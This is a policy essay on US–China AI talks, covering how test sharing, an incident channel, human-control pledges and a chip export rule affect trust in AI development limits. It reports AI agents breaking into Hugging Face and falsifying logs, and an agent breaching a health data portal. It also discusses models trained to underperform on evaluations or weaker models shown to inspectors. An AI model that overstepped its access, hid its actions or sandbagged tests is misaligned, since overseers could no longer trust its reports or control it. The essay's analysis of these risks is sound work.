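The table ranks four ways of cooperating on tests, from least to most revealing. The last two columns show whether an exploiter would refuse each one and what each would contribute to a later limit.

| Form | What it exposes | Would an exploiter refuse? | What a limit could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | Almost nothing new | No | Common procedures |
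| Sharing test questions | What a government worries about and can measure | Rarely | A common scale |
| Testing released models together | The testers' skill, and some details of the model | Rarely | Testers who get the same result |
| Opening unreleased models | How far a developer has got | Usually | A way to check models before release |

The ranking can change with the subject. Questions about how to make a pathogen more infectious could help a terrorist, so sharing them may be riskier than letting a rival test a published chatbot. Questions about whether a model obeys an instruction to shut down reveal much less. A CISS commentary describes misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups as the most promising first topic for the official dialogue (Tsinghua CISS). Such misuse would hurt both governments, which makes agreement easier, but an exploiter would fear it as much as a reciprocator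 does. Tests for it are also among the hardest to share safely.

**Publishing methods** is the form Bessent's words most naturally describe. A country seeking to exploit the other would accept it, since it could collect the other's advice and withhold its own best techniques. The exchange could still prevent some later arguments, for example if both sides agreed to record how many attempts each model had.

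Sharing test questions would let both sides measure models on the same scale, but a developer could train its model on the questions and get a misleadingly high score. The Americans could detect this by writing 500 questions and sending only 250 to Beijing. If a Chinese model then got 95% on the shared questions and 40% on the others, its developer had probably trained it on the shared ones.

A developer facing a limit would have the opposite incentive and would train its model to fail the tests. Withholding test questions would help less against that, because a model can learn to avoid a whole kind of task. An exploiter planning to deceive the testers might therefore be happy to receive the questions.

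Testing released models together is the nearest equivalent to the 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured the same nuclear explosions. Suppose a future limit applied to any model that could complete at least 60% of certain tasks. Because of chance, a model exactly at the limit would usually score anywhere from 53% to 67% on 200 such tasks. With about 1,000 tasks, the range would narrow to between 57% and 63%.

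A difference in skill between the testers would be a more serious problem. If American testers got 60% from a model and Chinese testers got 45% because they gave it fewer attempts, extra tasks wouldn't close the gap. The difference in skill would shift every reading in the same direction, as the wrong site correction did for Kazakhstan, and each government could sincerely accuse the other of cheating. Testing a published model together would reveal the gap before anything depended on the results.

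An exploiter would have little reason to refuse, since anyone can already use a released model, but American testers have easier access than Chinese ones. Several leading Chinese developers publish the files that make up their models, so American testers can run them without permission, as the American government's testing centre did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. The leading American companies mostly keep their models on their own servers and don't offer them in China, so Chinese testers would need permission. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two released models worldwide after a hacking incident that it linked to China. Washington might therefore be the more reluctant side, whatever its intentions.

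Opening unreleased models is the only form of cooperation that would reveal much about a rival's motives. Suppose that 30% of reciprocators and 5% of exploiters would agree to it. If a state began with 30% trust that its rival was a reciprocator, the rival's agreement would raise that trust to 72%, but the state would expect agreement only about one time in eight. A refusal would lower its trust only to 24%, since most reciprocators would also refuse, worried about theft, about revealing a lead that the rival might try to erase, and about revealing a lag that it might exploit. If 85% of reciprocators and 75% of exploiters would agree to joint tests of released models, agreement to those tests would raise trust only from 30% to 33%.

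A limit that applied before release would still need some access of this kind. It would also need proof that the testers had seen the developer's most capable model, since a laboratory could present a weaker one. Even if the laboratory presented its best model, the tests would show only what the testers managed to get it to do. A developer could also train a model to appear less capable. The Soviet Union had no equivalent way to make its explosion look smaller in 1988, because the physics of the rock determined how the shock wave reached the instruments.

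## The American–Chinese AI incident channel and the question of development limits

Besides the exchange of testing practices, Bessent wants the AI dialogue to produce a direct channel for either government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told the American government broadcaster Voice of America that she expected no breakthrough in November, but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. The consultant George Chen made a similar case for farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, suggesting that the two sides start with something fairly easy, which could "also build more mutual trust".

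The hardest bargain such a foundation might have to support is a development limit, a binding restriction on how far or how fast a state's developers may advance AI systems. Such a limit would be a collaboration problem for any government that hoped to keep advancing its systems while its rival stopped.

### One sentence in each text

Each government's account of the September summit devotes one sentence to the channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the main difference is that the Americans wrote "SI incidents" and the Chinese "AI incidents". The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. The Arabic news site Arab48 added that the White House hadn't named the agencies that would run it.

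Little had changed by mid-November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) called it a proposal.

The two governments had already held the dialogue once, as part of the trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had chaired that session and that the governments had confirmed the next one for 27 November. It isn't clear whether the November session took place.

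Holding the dialogue inside the trade talks gives it senior chairmen and regular meetings but also exposes it to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027. If the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue could stop with them, as the cross-Strait hotline did when Beijing cut off contact with Tsai's government.

The experts VOA interviewed disagreed about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous AI agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. In recent examples, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm,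 such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which would exclude some cases that Triolo's standard covers, such as an agent quietly reading files in a Chinese ministry.

Sisson separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction would be hard to apply, because a government could order an attack and then use the channel to call it an accident. The American and Chinese glossaries would not help much, since the experts haven't agreed on when an agent is out of control.

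Triolo also thought that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them. Until they do, silence on the channel could mean that nothing had happened, that the government didn't know, or that it was hiding something.

### Calls that nobody took

The American and Chinese presidents have had a hotline since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008, but neither country has been able to count on the other to answer in a crisis.

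On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take his calls. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's adviser on Asia, complained that calls on the hotlines with China rang in empty rooms. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

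These refusals fit the pattern in the Indian, Pakistani and cross-Strait agreements, in which governments cut off cooperation when doing so hurt the other side more than themselves. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and some Chinese officials have suspected that a reliable telephone line would mainly make those operations safer for the Americans. By not answering calls, Beijing withheld something Washington wanted.

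An AI incident could start in either country and harm both, so silence would usually be less useful as leverage. But a government whose system had caused the damage might still prefer not to answer. Officials who must wait for their leaders to choose a position also can't warn the other side in time about an agent that spreads within hours. The technical staff Triolo proposes could answer sooner if they were allowed to share facts without political approval. He thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

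### Opening the line and reporting on oneself

Neither government can learn much about the other's motives from the channel's opening. A government that planned to exploit the channel would want warnings about a rival's runaway AI systems as much as one that planned to reciprocate, and it could decide later which of its own incidents to report.

A government gives up more when it reports an incident that nobody else has noticed. It admits that one of its developers lost control of a system, and it may reveal what the system can do. Both a reciprocator and an exploiter would dislike this, but an exploiter might also lose a chance it had hoped for to use that ability by surprise.

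The next table uses illustrative figures. An observer starts with 30% trust and applies Bayes' rule to each act separately.

| What the rival does | Reciprocators that would do it | Exploiters that would do it | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the channel | 98% | 96% | 30% |
| Reports its own incident after the victim has traced it | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Reports its own incident before anyone else notices | 50% | 15% | 59% |
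| Conceals the incident, and the observer finds out | 50% | 85% | 20% |

For the early report, the calculation is

0.30 × 0.50 / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.150 / 0.255 ≈ 59%.

The value of a report depends mostly on its timing. Argentina's private letter to Brazil about its enrichment plant arrived only shortly before the public announcement, and an American message to Beijing about the Hugging Face break-in would have meant little once newspapers had covered it. An exploiter could also try to earn trust by reporting a trivial or staged incident, so the observer would need enough technical detail to judge how much the sender had revealed.

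Even if trust reached 59%, it would be trust in honesty about accidents, which may not predict much about willingness to accept limits. If only a quarter of the gain carried over, trust on limits would rise from 30% to 37%. The channel could still be worthwhile if it prevented a mistaken retaliation, which is how defenders of other confidence-building measures justify them.

### Pledges to keep humans in charge

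Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the pledge in its account of the meeting. The pledge that followed the Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026 is less definite. Bessent announced it in a television interview the next day, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

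Bessent also described the pledge in two ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then described an agreement covering only a "major military operation". In the Chinese account of the meeting, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, which is a broader and vaguer aim. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

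The nuclear pledge is close to a coordination problem, because even a government planning to exploit its rival has little wish to let software start a nuclear war. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, which is why the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system in the 1980s.

The 2026 pledge covers decisions in which automation could bring an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army had sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. An exploiter would therefore gain by breaking a strict version of the pledge.

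An exploiter wouldn't have to break the promise as Bessent described it. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets after three seconds is "involved", and nobody outside the headquarters can see whether the officer considered the list or just pressed a button. Liao warned that under wartime pressure commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions must stay in human hands. Agreeing to such definitions would be stronger evidence of good faith, because an exploiter would have more reason to refuse them.

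### The chip rule

The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced computing power during the same week, with a rule meant mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power through data centres in other countries. It released the rule on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

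Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will provide a company headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure accounts for the speed and precision of a chip's calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the department counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work across several sites. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients.

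The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent was therefore leading the dialogue on AI risks with China while his department helped restrict China's access to the technology. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule.

The rule is poor evidence of American motives. A government that wanted a permanent lead would have written it, but so would one that preferred mutual limits and didn't trust China to keep them. Beijing can reasonably conclude that Washington distrusts it, and Chinese leaders willing to reciprocate would need to know that before risking cooperation.

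### What the leaders have said about limits

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. He neither called for slower development nor opposed limits, so the evidence that China opposes them rests mainly on Trump's word.

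At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Bessent said the United States must stay ahead and that American frontier laboratories were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Trump's position then seemed to shift. On 20 November he told reporters that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He gave no details. In another interview he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. He also told reporters that whoever wins in AI wins. A government could adopt moderate safety rules and still refuse to slow its most capable developers, so the shift does not yet extend to development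 limits.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. VOA reports his reason: the United States has an advantage in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Each side can then see a limit as a way for the other to win, since the United States would be giving up its advantage and China would be agreeing to stay behind.

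### What each government would have to believe

A government considering a limit would need to believe that its rival prefers mutual limits to a lead, that the rival can make its own developers obey, and that inspectors could catch the rival cheating. The table shows how existing steps might affect each belief.

| Step | Prefers mutual limits to a lead | Can bind its developers | Inspectors could catch cheating |
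|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of terms and testing methods | Almost no effect | None | A little, if the methods are later used for inspection |
| Opening the incident channel | Almost none | None | None |
| Reporting an unnoticed incident | Some | Some, since the government knew what its developer had done | A little |
| Pledges on human control | Almost none | None, since they concern armed forces | None |
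| American chip rule | Lowers it in Beijing, if anything | Some, since Washington overruled chip sellers | Mixed |

A government's ability to bind its developers gets less attention than its motives, but it can matter as much. Suppose, again for illustration, that Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing prefers mutual limits and, separately, a 60% chance that Beijing can make its developers comply. If Washington can't detect cheating, it should expect compliance only 36% of the time, which is below the 50% needed in the stag hunt table. If prompt reports about Chinese incidents raised the second figure to 90%, the chance of compliance would rise to 54%, above that threshold, without any change in Washington's opinion of Beijing's motives.

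Each government has some evidence of how far the other can control its own companies. The Trump administration has shown it can act against American firms by pressing Anthropic to disable two released models and restricting what Nvidia may sell. China's government has wide powers over Chinese firms, but several of those firms publish their models' files, and no government can recall files that people abroad have copied. In a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the governments made those duties binding at home, each could watch whether the other enforced them.

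Better detection would also help. The early warning in the stag hunt example lowered the cut-off to 33%, so with similar warning even a 36% chance of compliance would be enough.

The chip rule both helps and hinders detection. It requires suppliers to find out who really uses large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres, and inspectors of a future limit would need the same kind of records. But it also gives Chinese companies a reason to rely on Chinese chips, which foreign suppliers can't trace. Trump said China would make its own chips if Americans didn't sell to it. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

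### Would a willing government hide its willingness?

The leaders' statements are hard to interpret because a government that would accept limits may have reason to deny it. Yoder (2026) explains that a state plays down the differences between its goals and its rival's when it wants to reassure the rival, but exaggerates them in coercive bargaining, because a rival that expects stubborn resistance will offer more.

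A government can bargain with a rival over one issue while being unsure of its intentions on another. In Yoder's example, the United States has bargained with China over Taiwan while remaining unsure whether China would uphold the existing economic order. A development limit could raise both problems within a single issue. Each government would want its rival to believe that it would keep a limit, and also that it would accept one only on good terms.

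A simple example shows when it would pay to look reluctant. Suppose that a limit would leave a state better off by 6, on any scale. If its rival knows this, it demands concessions worth 4, perhaps in chip licences or tariffs, and the state keeps 2. If the state pretends that it barely wants a limit, it pays only 1 and keeps 5. But there is a chance d that the rival takes the reluctance as a sign that the state would cheat, and gives up on the talks. Pretending is better if

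5(1 − d) > 2, which means d < 60%.

A state that wants a limit on AI development could gain by hiding that wish, unless its rival is fairly likely to take its reluctance as bad faith. Rivals are more likely to do so where trust is already low, which makes the pretence more dangerous.

Trump's statements fit this account only partly. A hard bargainer would oppose any rules that "control or stifle" AI, as he did, but would then ask for something in return for accepting limits. Trump announced joint guardrails without publicly asking China for anything. He may have been speaking mostly to American voters and investors. Xi's calls for human control could be reassurance, but he also has a reason to sound reasonable, since the chip rule shows what Washington can do to a country it distrusts.

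A government can reduce the conflict by saying publicly that it would keep a verified mutual limit and bargaining privately about what it wants in exchange. Yoder notes a similar problem with threats, which work only if the target believes that compliance will prevent the punishment. Washington's chip restrictions would be more useful in a negotiation if Beijing believed that Washington would ease them once China accepted a verified limit. If Beijing expects the restrictions to continue anyway, it has no reason to make concessions to have them removed. Bessent's remark that the United States must stay ahead makes it harder for Beijing to believe that Washington would ease them.

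Yoder's point that a rising exploiter behaves well while it is weak is another reason for doubt. Americans tend to apply this to China, which could accept modest rules now and abandon them after catching up. A Chinese official could also apply it to the United States. If American laboratories expect to gain a decisive lead, American restraint today does not show how the United States would act afterwards. Cooperation by either government while it is behind, or while the gap is small, would therefore not settle how it would behave once ahead.

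Yoder also thinks that domestic politics can bind a government to its threats more easily than to its reassurances. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but a hawkish public has little reason to punish one who breaks a promise of restraint towards a rival. Experiments suggest that leaders face less punishment for breaking such promises than for backing down from threats, or none. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", a promise that does not cover their successors.

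AI may be a partial exception, because some voters want limits for their own sake. VOA quotes an American congresswoman, Yassamin Ansari, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, and KJZZ reports that voters of both parties had opposed unchecked growth in data centres. A president who promised those voters a limit might lose their support by breaking the promise, whatever they thought of China. McManus and her coauthors make a similar argument about Gorbachev's reforms. But voters who oppose a data centre near their homes do not necessarily support an agreement with Beijing.

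### What an exploiter would lose

More informative steps would deprive an exploiter of something it needs to win. The next table ranks three of these steps from the smallest loss to the largest, assuming the government carries them out.

| Step | What an exploiter would lose | How it could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring its data centres | Places to hide a large training run | Leave one off the list |
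| Admitting foreign evaluators | Secrecy about how far its developers have got | Show them a weaker model |
| Pausing a large training run | Part of its lead, or time to catch up | Continue the work elsewhere |

An exploiter would give up least by declaring its data centres, because the largest ones are hard to hide. They are big and use a lot of electricity, so satellites and power records already reveal many of them. The list would become useful later if an intelligence agency found a large undeclared site. The agency would then have clear evidence of a breach, whereas today a secret data centre breaks no agreement. Some governments are already moving toward disclosure for commercial reasons. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

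Foreign evaluators would see how capable the models are, which satellites can't show. An exploiter would lose the chance to surprise its rival. A government would also have to make its own developers admit the evaluators, which would be some evidence that it could hold those developers to an agreement. But a laboratory could show the evaluators a weaker model, just as Argentina gave an American attaché a false tour of Pilcaniyeu.

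An exploiter would lose the most from a real pause, because it wants the lead. If a country that is six months ahead pauses for three months and its rival doesn't, it loses half its lead. If only the rival pauses, the gap grows to nine months. If both pause, the gap stays at six months, which suits the leader better than the follower, unless the follower fears the technology more than it fears being behind.

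The length of a pause matters too. If a later limit would last two years and each month were worth the same, a three-month pause would have a stakes ratio of 0.125. With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used, a state trusted at 30% needs a first step with a ratio of at least 0.60, or a pause of more than 14 months. Other payoffs would allow a shorter pause, but a few weeks is unlikely to be enough. A pause that short would also be ambiguous, because developers sometimes stop a run after finding a fault.

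The ranking changes if the rival can't verify a pause. A government could continue the work in an undeclared data centre while the rival saw only the announcement, so an exploiter would give up almost nothing by faking a pause. A government that wanted its pause to be believed would have to declare its data centres first and probably let inspectors monitor some of them. The declaration would help even if it had revealed little about the government's motives.

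### Theft, lost leads and hidden work

Many governments would reject these steps for fear of espionage. An evaluator inside a laboratory might learn how to train a better model or help to steal one. Because this danger is real, a refusal is weak evidence of bad intentions. The host could reduce the danger by keeping the model on its own computers and letting evaluators see only its answers to their questions. Evaluators from a third country might also be easier to accept, although both governments would have to trust them. Either arrangement would still reveal how capable the model is, since that is what evaluators come to learn, and a country with a large lead might think that too sensitive to share.

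Bessent's view that the best defence is to stay at the frontier is in effect a different objection, that any pause helps the more dangerous side. He has a point if China would use the pause to catch up and then ignore the limit. The risk would be smaller if both countries acted simultaneously and in short stages, but a government would have good reason to refuse even that if it believed a few months of secret work could produce a decisive advantage.

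Detection is therefore the main difficulty. A government can't see an improvement in training methods from outside, and a developer might spread a run over several smaller sites. The American chip rule is a partial answer. It depends on suppliers being able to identify the real customers behind foreign data centres and add up the computing power of linked sites, at a threshold of about 750 chips. A limit aimed at the largest training runs could probably use a much higher threshold, which would be easier to monitor.

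The chip rule, however, depends on American control of the supply. A data centre that refuses to identify its customers may lose access to American chips, but Washington has no similar leverage over Chinese data centres that use Chinese chips, and Beijing has none over American data centres. Inspectors would need to count the chips in both countries with the consent of both governments, which neither has publicly proposed.
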